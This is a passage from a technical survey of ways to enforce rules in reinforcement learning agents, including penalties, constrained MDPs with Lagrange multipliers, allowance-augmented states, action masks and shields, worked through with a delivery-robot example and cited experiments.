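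The theorem also assumes that the agent finds an exactly optimal policy. In practice, most modern learning programs store their value estimates in a neural network, where changing the estimate for one state also changes the estimates for others. A large penalty outside the kernel can then distort the estimates inside it. Massiani and colleagues call it an important open question whether a finite penalty is still enough in this case. Their result covers only the finished policy, so it places no limit on violations during training.

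*Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) extends the analysis to entropy-regularised learning, a common method that rewards an agent for keeping its choices varied, with the size of the reward set by a temperature, α. The optimal policy under this method gives every action some probability, including the forbidden ones, so no finite penalty can make it completely safe.

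A large enough penalty can make the probability of unsafe actions as small as the designer wants. If the agent always takes its most probable action after training, a finite penalty is enough to make it completely safe.

Suppose the delivery robot makes one random choice between its two routes and then follows the chosen route to the end. Under this method, the probability that it enters the room is

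1 / (1 + e^((p − 1.71)/α))

At a temperature of 1, the probability of a violation is 3.6% with a penalty of 5 and 0.025% with a penalty of 10. At a temperature of 2, a penalty of 10 gives 1.6%. A designer who raises the temperature to get more varied behaviour therefore has to raise the penalty too, to keep violations as rare.

### Calculating the weight

Designers usually choose penalties by trial and error. Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues instead calculate the size of the penalty in *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning* (2022). In their example, an agent on its way to work finds litter blocking its path. It can throw the litter aside, which may hit another agent, or carry it to a bin, which takes longer.

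The agent has two separate rewards. The individual reward is 20 for reaching its destination and −1 for every other step. The ethical reward is −1 for hitting the other agent and +1 for using the bin. The agent learns from a combination of the two:

individual reward + w × ethical reward

To find the smallest weight w that makes the agent behave as ethically as possible, the method first computes the convex hull, which consists of every policy that is best for some value of w. In this game there are three:

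| Policy | Individual return | Ethical return | Best when w is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unethical | 4.67 | −0.50 | Below 5.2 |
| Regimented | 1.43 | 0.12 | Between 5.2 and 7 |
| Ethical | 0.59 | 0.24 | Above 7 |

The method then takes the two policies with the highest ethical returns and finds the weight at which they tie. Here, 0.59 + 0.24w equals 1.43 + 0.12w when w = 7, so any larger weight works. The researchers used 7.1, and the agent learned to take the litter to the bin.

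The regimented policy never hits anyone, so it would pass a boolean check on hitting, but it makes less use of the bin. The weighted reward can also encourage good actions that no rule requires, which blocking bad actions cannot do.

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues prove that a sufficient weight exists for every finite problem in which at least one fully ethical policy is possible. With that weight, the agent can still break the norm but no longer gains by doing so. In his doctoral thesis, *Reinforcement Learning for Value Alignment* (2023), Rodríguez Soto describes this as designing an environment where ethical behaviour is in the agent's own interest. He applies the method to a conversational agent that surveys players during a game and has to ask its questions respectfully while collecting as much information as it can.

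This calculation weakens the claim that penalties need no model. An agent can learn from a penalty without one, but the algorithm that finds the convex hull requires a model of how the environment responds to each action. The threshold also applies only to the rewards used to calculate it. If the individual rewards in the litter game doubled, the threshold would rise from 7 to 14.

Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, look for a penalty that works whatever the task's ordinary rewards are, in environments where actions don't always have the intended effect. They consider failures that end the task, without discounting. A risky policy can gain at most the difference between the highest and lowest rewards, multiplied by the longest expected length of an attempt, D. If the risky policy raises the chance of failure by at least C, the following penalty is large enough to cancel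 the gain:

penalty > (r_max − r_min) × D / C

For example, if taking the risk raises the chance of failure by only 10 percentage points, C is 0.1 and the penalty has to be ten times the possible gain. The penalty has to be larger when the agent has less control over whether it fails.

Since D and C are hard to measure, Nangue Tasse and colleagues also give a rough method that needs no model. The agent tracks the highest and lowest values it has estimated so far and uses the gap between them as the penalty. A human no longer has to guess the penalty, but the estimate lacks the exact formula's guarantee.

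### Soft constraints in planners

Planners can also penalise a plan that breaks a rule instead of discarding it. The planner adds a penalty to the plan's score and looks for the plan with the lowest total. The survey *Answer Set Planning* (2022) reports that most planners that handle preferences use PDDL3, a language for describing planning problems in which preferences ultimately become a number.

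*Configuration Migration Planning through Decoupled Modeling and Searching* (2026) shows how this works for a planner that decides the order of configuration updates. An operator may prefer one update to come before another, although either order is safe. If the planner applies them in the wrong order, a fact called "violated" becomes true, and the planner must incur a penalty before it can continue extending the plan. The plan with the lowest total penalty is the one that satisfies the most preferences.

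Keyder and Geffner (2014), in *Soft Goals Can Be Compiled Away*, prove that a planner needs no special support for such preferences. They turn each optional goal into a compulsory one that the planner can meet in two ways at the end of the plan. If the original goal is true, an action called "collect" meets the new goal at zero cost. If it is false, an action called "forgo" meets it at a cost equal to the value of the missed goal. An ordinary planner that minimises cost then ranks the plans correctly.

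The delivery robot's optional goal would be "has never entered the room", with a penalty of p for failing it. If each move adds a penalty of 1 and there is no discounting, the total penalty is 2 + p for the short route and 4 for the long one, so the planner chooses the long route when p is more than 2.

Keyder and Geffner tested the method on problems from international planning competitions. An ordinary planner working on the translated problems found the best plan in nearly nine-tenths of 110 cases, while the best of three specialised planners did so in 34 of them. Penalties are therefore practical for planners, but they don't reduce the search as cutting every forbidden branch immediately does, because the planner has to keep a rule-breaking plan in the search for as long as it might still be the best.

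### Why not simply use an enormous penalty?

Very large penalties disrupt learning, so setting p to a million is not a practical way to avoid these calculations. Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, object that penalty methods need careful tuning and often large penalties, and that a badly chosen penalty leads to either excessive caution or continued violations. Nangue Tasse and colleagues observed the same trade-off in a small simulated world with a pool of lava, where small penalties produced unsafe policies and large ones slowed learning.

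Suppose the delivery robot's penalty is 1,000. The short route then has a return of −991, and a 1% error in estimating this is larger than the return from a successful delivery. A neural network trained to reduce its largest errors will concentrate on how bad the room is and may learn little about delivering parcels. An agent that has received such a penalty once may also stop exploring anywhere near the room, including corridors it is allowed to use.

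Massiani and colleagues accept this objection and recommend the smallest penalty that is large enough, even though their theorem permits any larger one. Some learning methods adjust the penalty during training to find that value.

However, the smallest sufficient penalty can stop working if the parcel's value rises. A penalty of 2 keeps the delivery robot out of the room when the parcel is worth 10, but not when it is worth 12, because the threshold is then 2.05. The designer could instead set the penalty at 20% of the parcel's value, which is always above the threshold of 17.1%. As long as both routes were open, the robot would then stay out of the room for every parcel, including the urgent medicine.

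## The case for tolerating a limited amount of violation

A designer who sets a penalty for entering the private room then has to work out how often the robot will enter anyway. Alternatively, the designer can state how much violation is acceptable, such as one trip in ten, and an algorithm finds the penalty that achieves this.

Supporters argue that people find it easier to say how often a rule may be broken than to set the penalty for breaking it. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, tested how hard it is to find good penalties by trial and error. Their simulated agent had to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying off lava 99% of the time and having energy left 99% of the time. They tried seven penalty sizes for each rule. With the first two rules, only 2 of the 49 combinations produced an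 agent that kept both rules and still performed well. With all three, none of the 343 combinations did.

A stated violation rate, such as one trip in ten, also keeps its meaning when the reward changes. A penalty, however, has to rise with the parcel's value to keep the robot out of the room.

### Turning a check into a cost

The standard mathematical form of this idea is the constrained Markov decision process. It adds a cost to the agent's decision problem, separate from the reward, and a limit d:

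maximise the expected return, subject to: expected total cost ≤ d

"Expected" means averaged over many runs. A problem can have several costs, each with its own limit. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) argues that most problems people want to solve are easiest to specify with several objectives.

A boolean check c(s, a, s') gives a cost of 1 when it is false and 0 when it is true, so the total cost of a run is the number of violations. Roy and colleagues recommend such costs because dividing the limit on violations by the number of steps gives a rate between 0 and 1. Other costs have no natural scale, so designers may have to train an agent without limits to see what values are typical.

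Suppose the delivery robot may enter the private room on at most one trip in ten. If it takes the short route on a fraction q of its trips, its average return is

9q + 7.29(1 − q) = 7.29 + 1.71q

This rises with q, so the best policy uses the whole allowance. It takes the short route with probability 0.1 and earns 7.461.

No fixed penalty makes this policy better than every other. With a penalty p, the average becomes 7.29 + (1.71 − p)q, so the robot always enters the room if p is below 1.71 and never enters if p is above it. If p is exactly 1.71, the average is 7.29 for every value of q, so the robot has no reason to prefer entering on 10% of trips to entering on all of them.

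### A penalty that adjusts itself

The usual solution is a penalty that changes during training, called a Lagrange multiplier and written λ. The agent learns from the reward minus λ times the cost. After each round of training, the algorithm compares the measured cost with the limit and updates the multiplier:

λ ← max(0, λ + η × (measured cost − d))

The step size η sets how fast λ changes. The penalty rises when the agent exceeds the limit and falls when the agent is below it, but never below zero.

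Suppose η is 0.5, λ starts at 0, and the delivery robot learns the best policy for the current λ in every round. At first it always takes the short route. Its cost is 1 per trip, which is 0.9 over the limit, so λ rises by 0.45 per round. After four rounds λ is 1.80, and the robot switches to the long route. Its cost is now 0.1 under the limit, so λ falls by 0.05 per round. When λ reaches 1.70, the robot takes the short route for one round, and λ rises to 2.15. The robot then repeats a cycle of nine rounds on the long route and one on the short route.

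The average over each cycle is exactly right, with one trip in ten through the room and a return of 7.461, but no single round has the right policy. A designer who stops training and installs the latest policy gets a robot that either always enters the room or never does. *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* (2026) objects to guarantees about averages because people deploy one policy, not the average of every policy that training produced.

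That work uses regularisation to try to produce a final policy that is good in itself. Regularisation adds a term to the objective to stabilise learning, and the bonus for varied behaviour described earlier is a common form. With that bonus and a temperature of 1, the delivery robot enters the room on 10% of its trips when the penalty is fixed at 3.91.

Real agents also take time to respond to a new λ, which keeps rising in the meantime and then makes them too cautious. Belouadah and colleagues add a correction that pushes the policy back towards the limit as soon as the agent exceeds it, without waiting for λ. The correction is gentler where a small change in policy has a large effect on the cost, which reduces overshooting. It disappears once the agent is within the limit, so it doesn't change which policies solve the original problem.

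### The monitoring problem

The delivery robot's difficulty is general. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates it with an agent that moves between three places, R₀, R₁ and R₂. From R₀ it must go to R₁ or R₂. From either of those it can stay or return to R₀. It must spend at least a third of its time in each of R₁ and R₂, and as much of the rest as possible in R₀.

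The agent can solve this by tossing a fair coin at every step to choose between its two options. It then spends a third of its time in each place, which is the largest share the two requirements allow for R₀.

A designer might try to produce this behaviour with a reward of 1 for each step in R₀, λ₁ for each step in R₁ and λ₂ for each step in R₂:

| Weights | Best behaviour |
|---|---|
| Both below 1 | Return to R₀ at every opportunity, spending half the time there |
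| λ₁ above 1 and above λ₂ | Stay in R₁ for ever |
| λ₂ above 1 and above λ₁ | Stay in R₂ for ever |
| Both exactly 1 | Every policy earns the same |

The behaviours in the first three rows each break at least one requirement. In the last row, the right policy ties for best with every wrong policy.

An ordinary decision problem always has an optimal policy that isn't randomised, but a problem with limits may be solvable only by a randomised policy. Any weights that make a randomised policy optimal also make some non-randomised policy equally good, so they don't determine which of the tied policies the agent should follow.

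Calvo-Fullana and colleagues solve this by adding the multipliers to the agent's state. During training, the agent learns what to do for every combination of multiplier values. After training, the multipliers keep updating while the agent works, so they record how far it has fallen behind on each requirement. In the monitoring problem, λ₁ rises while the agent neglects R₁, which eventually makes the agent move there and stay long enough to make up the deficit.

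An agent run in this way provably meets every requirement in the long run with probability 1, and its average reward falls short of the best possible by at most an amount proportional to η. In a larger simulation, the agent had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four different regions. It met all four requirements in each of 100 runs of 200,000 steps.

Updating the multipliers without adding them to the state also gives the right averages, but the agent has to relearn its behaviour each time they change. In the three-place problem, such an agent took about 8,000 rounds to switch after λ₁ passed 1, and it fell further behind on its requirement in the meantime.

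### Why a good average can hide a bad day

Suppose the delivery robot makes 20 trips a day and updates λ every night. Its limit of one trip in ten allows an average of two entries a day. In the cycle described above, it stays out of the room for nine days and enters it 20 times on the tenth.

The constrained decision process gives no reason to prefer two entries every day to the other pattern, because both average two entries a day and 7.461 per trip. Moghimi and Ávila Pires point out in *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) that an optimal policy under an average limit may mix rare catastrophes with frequent excessive caution. In one of their tests, an agent trained with an ordinary multiplier had an average cost of 19.2 against a limit of 25, but exceeded the limit in 29% of runs.

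The way researchers add up violations can also hide the problem. *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs* (2026) distinguishes soft violation, which lets good periods cancel out bad ones, from hard violation, which counts only the bad ones. The delivery robot is 18 entries over its limit on the bad day and 2 under it on each of the other nine, so its soft violation over the ten days is zero. Its hard violation keeps growing by 18 every ten days.

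Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2023), in *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties*, compare limits on the average with three stricter kinds. The delivery robot's cycle would fail all three in these examples:

| What the limit applies to | Example | The robot's result |
|---|---|---|
| The average | At most 2 entries a day on average | 2 (met) |
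| The chance of going over | More than 2 entries on at most 5% of days | 10% (broken) |
| The average excess | At most 0.5 entries a day above 2, on average | 1.8 (broken) |
| Every run | Never more than 2 entries in a day | 20 (broken) |

### Keeping the remaining allowance in the state

An agent can obey a limit on every run only if it knows how much of its allowance is left. *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) adds this number to the state. The number starts at the limit, d, and falls by the amount each step uses up. If it drops below zero, the agent receives an infinite penalty, which the software approximates with a large finite one. The paper's motivating example is an aircraft, for which a 0.99 probability of landing safely may not be enough.

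With two entries allowed per day, the delivery robot could take the short route on its first two trips and the long route on the other 18. Its average return is (2 × 9 + 18 × 7.29)/20 = 7.461, the same as before, and it never exceeds the limit. The policy involves no randomness, because the robot changes routes when its count of entries reaches two. If some parcels were worth more than others, the robot could also learn to save its two entries for the most valuable ones.

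A fixed penalty works again once the count is in the state. Jiang and colleagues charge the agent λ for every unit of cost in a run that exceeds the limit, and nothing in a run that stays within it. They prove that an infinite λ enforces the limit on every run. To keep the chance of exceeding the limit below α, a finite λ is enough if it is at least

(best return with no limit − best return with the limit on every run) / (α × limit)

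For a day of 20 trips, the two best returns are 180 and 149.22. A λ of 30.78/(0.05 × 2) = 307.8 is therefore enough to keep bad days below 5%. The formula covers the worst case, and the value it gives can be far higher than necessary. Here any λ above 1.54 is enough, because 18 extra entries gain the robot 30.78 but add 20λ to its penalty.

Because the allowance is part of the state, one trained agent can work with different limits. Moghimi and Ávila Pires train their agent with a range of starting allowances, so the operator can choose the limit afterwards. They also found that the agent learned better when the count of violations ignored discounting. Sootla and colleagues divide the remaining allowance by the discount factor at every step, so at γ = 0.9 a single early violation counts as more than eight violations after 20 steps. The agent then has to learn about a much wider range of allowance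 values.

Brahmanage and Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Hard Constraints*, use the remaining allowance to block actions, much as a shield does. Their method estimates the lowest expected total violation after each action and blocks the action if that exceeds the allowance. It learns these estimates from existing records, such as ship tracks in the Singapore Strait, where nobody could let an agent learn by trial and error.

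Subtracting the exact cost from the agent's allowance doesn't work for this method when outcomes are uncertain. If an agent has an allowance of 0.5, it might consider an action that is equally likely to lead to a place where one violation is unavoidable or to a place where none is. The expected cost is 0.5, so the method permits the action. If the agent ends up in the first place, its allowance is still 0.5 but every remaining action has an expected cost of at least 1, so the method permits none of them. Brahmanage and Kumar therefore update the allowance by a different rule in uncertain environments. The limit they aim to enforce is again on the average cost.

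Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, keep a running total of how far the agent is over its limit and replace the infinite penalty with a bounded one. They assign the total a potential, which is zero while the agent is within its limit and rises as it goes further over. At each step, they subtract any increase in the potential from the agent's reward and add back any decrease.

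This resembles the potential-based shaping that failed to keep the robot out of the room because leaving cancelled the penalty. In this case, the robot can cancel the penalty only by breaking the rule less often than the limit allows until it has made up the excess.

Yu and colleagues prove that the agent's lost reward and its net excess cost over T steps both grow no faster than about √T. Their algorithm is the first computationally efficient one to achieve this for agents that work indefinitely without resets, in environments with finitely many states where the agent need not visit every state. If an agent runs for 100 times as long, the bound on its excess cost grows only about tenfold, so the bound per step falls to about a tenth. But good periods cancel out bad ones in this total, so the theorem does not rule out a day with 20 entries.

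### Which ethical rules suit a limit

A limit on violations suits duties whose occasional neglect is a minor nuisance, such as not interrupting people or not blocking a corridor. Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein, in *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making*, set such a limit for prima facie duties, which hold unless a more important duty overrides them. Each neglected duty has a penalty, and the expected total penalty must stay below a tolerance τ. For absolute prohibitions, they instead rule out any action that could lead to a forbidden state. Their self-driving car might be allowed to speed on a motorway in some circumstances, but never near a school.

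They also define the "price of morality" as the most expected return an agent gives up, from any starting state, by following its ethical rules. At the start of a delivery, a complete ban on entering the room lowers the robot's expected return by 1.71, and a limit of one trip in ten lowers it by 9 − 7.461 = 1.539. Allowing violations on a tenth of trips therefore recovers only a tenth of the loss, which is a weak reason to disturb the resident at all.

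The main ethical objection is that an average treats violations as interchangeable. If a robot makes nine considerate trips and enters someone's room on the tenth, the first nine do not help that person. The objection is much stronger if the violation is an injury. Some formal accounts of machine ethics rule out such trade-offs. *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* (2023) includes a set of forbidden states that no benefit can outweigh when outcomes are certain.

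Few critics could demand zero risk, since almost any movement near people has some chance of hurting someone. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) treats a moral constraint as a filter that keeps only courses of action sufficiently unlikely to violate it. This filter allows accidents but not planned violations. The mixed policy fails because the robot is certain to enter the room whenever it takes the short route. A constrained decision process cannot distinguish deliberate entries from accidental ones, since it assigns both a cost of 1.

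Supporters can reply that a designer can set the limit for grave harms at zero. Because costs are never negative, an average of zero means that violations have zero probability, so in theory the limit becomes a prohibition. Learning to obey it is harder. With d = 0, λ can rise but never fall, and at a step size of 0.5 the delivery robot goes through the room for four rounds before λ reaches 2 and the robot changes route. The theorems of Calvo-Fullana and colleagues and of Yu and colleagues don't cover this case, because they assume that some policy stays strictly below the limit, and no policy can have fewer than zero violations.

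## Which method lets an agent learn better

A block, unlike a penalty, keeps a delivery robot out of a private room from the start. But it changes what an agent experiences during training, so it can affect how fast the agent learns its task and whether it learns the rule.

### Masks and penalties in a strategy game

*A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) compared masks with penalties in µRTS, a very simple real-time strategy game. The agents had to use a worker to harvest resources and carry them to a base. An agent earned a reward of 1 when the worker picked up a load and another 1 when the worker delivered it.

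At every step, the agent chose a square on the map and gave an order to the unit there. Usually only two squares held a unit it could command, so on a large map nearly every choice was invalid and achieved nothing. Some agents had a mask that offered only valid units. The others could choose any square and lost 0, 0.01, 0.1 or 1 for each invalid choice. The returns below are averages over four training runs:

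| Map | Chance that a random square is valid | Return with a mask | Return with the best penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 12.5% | 40 | 40 |
| 10×10 | 2% | 40 | 0.5 |
| 16×16 | 0.8% | 40 | 1 |
| 24×24 | 0.35% | 40 | 0.5 |

Even on the smallest map, only the penalty of 0.01 reached 40. A penalty of 0.1 gave 30, and a penalty of 1 gave nothing. On the 10×10 and 16×16 maps, the agents with penalties above zero made almost no invalid choices by the end of training, but they harvested almost nothing.

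One reason is that an agent without a mask rarely finds a reward by chance. On the largest map, a random choice finds a valid unit about once in 288 steps, and a game lasts at most 200 steps. Masked agents earned their first reward within the first 0.08% of training on every map, while those without a mask needed between 0.4% and 3.4%.

The other reason lies in how these agents learn. A neural network gives each action a score, and the program turns the scores into probabilities. After each attempt, the program changes the scores by an amount called the policy gradient, which makes actions that led to high returns more likely. Huang and Ontañón use an example with four equally likely actions, of which C is invalid. The first two rows below are theirs, and the same formula gives the third:

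| What happens | Change to A | Change to B | Change to C | Change to D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A earns 1, no mask | +0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| A earns 1, C masked | +0.67 | −0.33 | 0 | −0.33 |
| C costs 1, no mask | +0.25 | +0.25 | −0.75 | +0.25 |

Penalising an invalid action lowers its score and raises the scores of all other actions equally, whether or not they are valid. On a map with 576 squares, of which two are valid, one penalty lowers the score of one invalid square and raises the scores of the other 573 invalid squares. A neural network can generalise from one square to another, but it still needs many penalties to find the two valid squares, while a masked agent can choose only those two from the start.

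Huang and Ontañón also prove that the masked update is a correct policy gradient for the masked policy. Programmers sometimes apply the mask when the agent chooses an action but leave it out when they compute the update. Agents trained that way still did well, but on the largest map they took 49% of the training time to solve the task, compared with 18% for the correct version.

The µRTS result has limited relevance to ethical rules, because the mask in µRTS removes only invalid moves, which are harmless but could never earn reward. The delivery robot's forbidden move is a shortcut that does earn reward. It is also one of only a few moves, so masking it saves the robot very little searching.

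### Learning behind a shield

Alshiekh and colleagues show that an agent can still learn the best policy a shield allows, even though the shield blocks actions that would work. The shield and the environment together form another ordinary decision problem, so any learning program guaranteed to solve such problems will solve this one too. This holds only if the agent can observe the shield's state and any shield that replaces actions chooses the replacements with fixed probabilities.

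Experiments compared how fast agents learned with and without a shield. In a water-tank simulation, all the agents found an optimal policy, but the shielded ones found it much sooner. In a driving simulation, the shielded car learned faster and never crashed, while the unshielded car was still crashing when the experiment ended. In the submarine game *Seaquest*, the shield enforced its rules without improving or worsening the agent's performance.

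In two small grid worlds, a robot had to visit coloured regions in a fixed order. Agents that gave the shield a ranked list of three actions learned faster, because the program could update its estimates for up to four actions after a single step. In the grid with a moving opponent, only the agent that ranked three actions and received no penalty for blocked ones found the shortest path. Agents that proposed one action at a time or received penalties settled on a longer route.

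In the other grid, an unshielded agent reached the highest reward with an ordinary penalty but never with a large one. Nangue Tasse and colleagues saw the same trade-off between large penalties and learning in their lava world.

The shield also did better in more recent tests by Pranger and Könighofer. In one of their two grid worlds, an agent crosses slippery ground beside lava, and in the other it must avoid a patrolling opponent. Agents receive a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for falling into the lava or being caught, so even the "unshielded" agents were penalised. Over five runs, the unshielded agents in the lava world reached a reasonable reward but fell in throughout training. Those in the other world never learned to avoid the opponent, while the shielded agents soon reached the goal reliably. They tested only one size of penalty, so a better choice might have narrowed the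 gap.

### Blocking and penalising at once

Many designs block a violation and also penalise the attempt. The monitoring framework of Mallozzi and colleagues does both in its "enforcing" mode. They tested it on a simulated robot that had to cross two rooms to reach a goal. Water covered a quarter of the free squares, and stepping into it ended the run. The robot also had to switch on a light to see into the second room and open a door to enter it.

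The researchers generated 30 random layouts at each of five sizes. On each layout, they trained ten robots with five monitors and ten without any, which makes 3,000 training runs in 150 environments. The monitors blocked every violation. The last two columns of the table cover only runs in which the robot learned the task:

| Grid | Monitored runs that learned the task | Unmonitored runs that learned it | How much faster with monitors | Deaths per unmonitored run |
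|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7×7 | 96% | 78% | 46% | 4,484 |
| 9×9 | 91% | 48% | 39% | 8,302 |
| 11×11 | 81% | 33% | 42% | 5,970 |
| 13×13 | 55% | 9% | 41% | 2,664 |
| 15×15 | 66% | 2% | 55% | 3,053 |

The 55% speed-up on the largest grid is the least reliable figure, because the agent learned the task in only six of the 300 unmonitored runs there. The difference in how many runs succeeded is stronger evidence.

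Even so, the experiment cannot separate the effect of blocking from the effect of penalising. The monitors blocked violations and also took 0.1 from the robot's reward for each attempt, and Mallozzi and colleagues did not run a third group with monitors that only penalised. All the robots, monitored or not, lost 10 for dying. Two of the five monitors also did part of the robot's job by forcing it to switch on the light and open the door whenever it came across them, which is help that a rule keeping a robot out of a private room would not give.

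### The same check as an override and as a penalty

*Learning When to Act* (Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues, 2026) made a fairer comparison by using the same check for both methods. In simulation, its agents had to balance a pendulum, a pole on a cart and a small drone. Each agent chose a control signal and how long to hold it before deciding again. Longer intervals earned more reward because they reduce the communication and computation a real device would need.

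The check predicts whether the device will tilt beyond a fixed angle before the next decision. In the override version, a failed check hands control to a standard backup controller for the shortest possible interval. In the Lagrangian version, the action goes ahead and the agent pays a penalty that adjusts itself during training, as λ does, with a limit of 1% on failed checks. The figures below are averages over three runs, using the best version of each agent saved during training:

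| Device | Average interval with override | Average interval with penalty | Time beyond the angle with override | Time beyond the angle with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.385 s | 0.304 s | 0% | 8.0% |
| Pole on a cart | 0.308 s | 0.149 s | 0% | 0% |
| Drone | 0.281 s | 0.188 s | 0% | 35.4% |

The override did at least as well on safety and better on performance in every case. Haroon and colleagues explain that an agent with an override can commit to long intervals because the backup controller will take over if one goes wrong. An agent with only a penalty has to keep its distance from the limit.

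The penalised agents also got worse as training continued. By the end, the pendulum was beyond the angle 43% of the time, though this varied widely between runs, and the drone was beyond it 59% of the time. The pole on a cart stayed below 1%, but this figure is misleading because an attempt ends as soon as the pole passes 12 degrees, the same limit the check uses, so violations cannot accumulate. Many attempts by the final penalised agents ended early.

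The override agents also lost 100 points each time the override acted, so the experiment compares a block plus a penalty with a penalty alone. The 0% is partly a measured result, although Haroon and colleagues describe it as true by construction. Their proof shows only that the backup controller reduces a measure of the device's overall deviation, and they acknowledge that the tilt itself could still rise briefly.

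The results were different on a fourth device, a more realistic drone that moves in three dimensions. The penalised agent had no violations and an average interval of 0.31 seconds, against 0.30 for the override agent. Both agents used a learning program that rewards varied behaviour, which the researchers credit with keeping the penalised agent away from the limit. The poor results on the simpler devices may therefore be due as much to the learning program as to the penalty.

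### What the agent has learned without its block

Blocking can produce an agent that performs well only while the block is there. Huang and Ontañón tested this by removing the mask from trained agents:

| Map | Return with the mask | Return after removing it | Invalid units chosen per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 40 | 33.5 | 64 |
| 10×10 | 40 | 25.9 | 129 |
| 16×16 | 40 | 17.3 | 165 |
| 24×24 | 40 | 17.4 | 150 |

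On the three larger maps, these agents still earned far more than agents trained with penalties. They had learned how to harvest, but they spent most of a 200-step game choosing invalid units. That is tolerable when an invalid choice only wastes a step, but 165 invalid choices would be disastrous if each one meant entering somebody's room.

The gradient for a masked action's score is zero, so the score gets no direct update and training doesn't teach the network to score the action low. After the designer removes the mask, the action's probability depends on whatever score the network happens to produce.

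Suppose the delivery robot learns with a table of Q-values and a mask that blocks it from entering the private room. It learns that the long route is worth 7.29, but it learns nothing about the room because it never enters, so the action of entering keeps its starting value. When someone removes the mask, the robot stays out if that value was 0 and enters if it was 10.

Suppose the shield corrects the robot's choice instead of limiting it. When the robot proposes to enter, the shield sends it along the corridor, and the program credits "enter" with the return that follows. Entering then appears to be worth 7.29, the same as the corridor, so the robot has no reason to prefer either action. If the program subtracts a penalty p for each blocked proposal, entering appears to be worth 7.29 − p, and any p above zero makes the robot prefer the corridor. Without the shield, p would have to exceed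 1.71, because entering actually returns 9. One advantage of combining the two methods is therefore that a small penalty is enough, because the block prevents the agent from discovering the violation's higher return. The preference may not last if the robot goes on learning after the shield is removed.

In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues tested feedback about blocked actions in a two-player version of the game *Snake*. Their shield calculates each action's risk of a collision over the next several moves. A strict version blocks any action with a risk above 1%, and a lenient version blocks only those above 50%. Some agents lost 100 points for each action the shield blocked, while others received no information about blocked actions. Another group trained without a shield and lost 100 points whenever they lost a game.

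All the shielded agents earned more than the unshielded ones during training. The researchers then had the trained agents play 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with the strict one. These are the results for agents whose rewards encouraged them to take risks:

| Training | Games won without a shield | Games won with a shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Strict shield, no feedback | 698 | 906 |
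| Strict shield, feedback | 776 | 919 |
| Lenient shield, feedback | 741 | 925 |

Agents that received no feedback failed to learn the rule, treating dangerous moves as reasonable alternatives because they had never been penalised for them. Feedback helped, and with more cautious agents the strict shield's feedback also clearly reduced collisions. But agents trained without a shield were still the best at avoiding collisions on their own. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that the shield's penalties come too early for agents to understand easily, since they apply to a move that might cause a collision several moves later, whereas an unshielded agent is penalised when it crashes.

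With the shield on, the four kinds of agent performed almost equally well, and none lost a game through a collision. The training method therefore matters mainly if the shield might fail or someone might switch it off.

The work of Haroon and colleagues suggests that an agent can sometimes learn to manage without its block. Their best override agents needed the override in at most 2% of steps on the three simpler devices, and never on the three-dimensional drone. However, this held only under familiar conditions. When the researchers reduced the mass of the cart and pole by 30%, the override had to act in 14% of steps, so removing it because it had rarely been needed before would have been premature.

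### Penalties in training and blocks in use

In *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*, Kushwaha and Biron (2025) recommend that the agent first learn with penalties and then work behind a hard block. They consider penalties suitable for exploring in simulation, where a violation harms nobody, and blocks suitable wherever a single violation would be catastrophic.

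The first row of the *Snake* table is a direct test of this proposal. Agents that learned from penalties alone won 913 games once they had a shield, about as many as any other group. They also won 870 without it, the most of any group, so they would be the best placed if the shield failed. However, they collided many times during training, which is harmless in a computer game but would matter in a building with people in it.

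The penalty also has to be large enough to work without a block. Suppose the delivery robot trains with a penalty of 1, which is below the threshold of 1.71, and the designer then adds a block that makes the robot wait whenever it proposes a forbidden move. The robot has learned that the short route is best, so it goes to the private room, repeatedly proposes to enter and is made to wait, and never delivers the parcel. With a penalty of 2, it would have learned to take the long route, and the block would be needed only if something went wrong.

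An agent that trains with the block in place avoids this problem, because it learns how the block affects its plans. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026) recommend such training for robots with many joints in *FAITH*. They argue that when one policy learns both a task and a safety rule, improvements in one can undo improvements in the other. They therefore use a separate neural network as a filter, which learns to change each proposed action as little as possible while keeping the robot safe. The task policy receives only the ordinary reward, with no penalties, but it learns from the results of the filtered actions.

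The researchers prove that the best policy trained with a perfect filter earns as much as the best safe policy of any kind. Their actual filter is only approximate. In simulation, a humanoid robot with 29 joints had to walk while staying clear of a protected area. With the filter, it achieved a safety rate of 99.95% and kept 97% of the return it earned without one. In a much simpler test, with an object moving along a line, the method earned more than every penalty-based method that was equally safe. They also demonstrated the trained policies on a physical humanoid.

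This is the best evidence so far that an agent can learn a difficult task without losing much performance while a filter blocks its dangerous actions. But the filter had to learn what is dangerous from records that included unsafe behaviour, so training was not free of violations, as it is with a shield that has a correct model. Zhang and colleagues also do not train the task policy to follow the rule, so the robot needs its filter for as long as it works.

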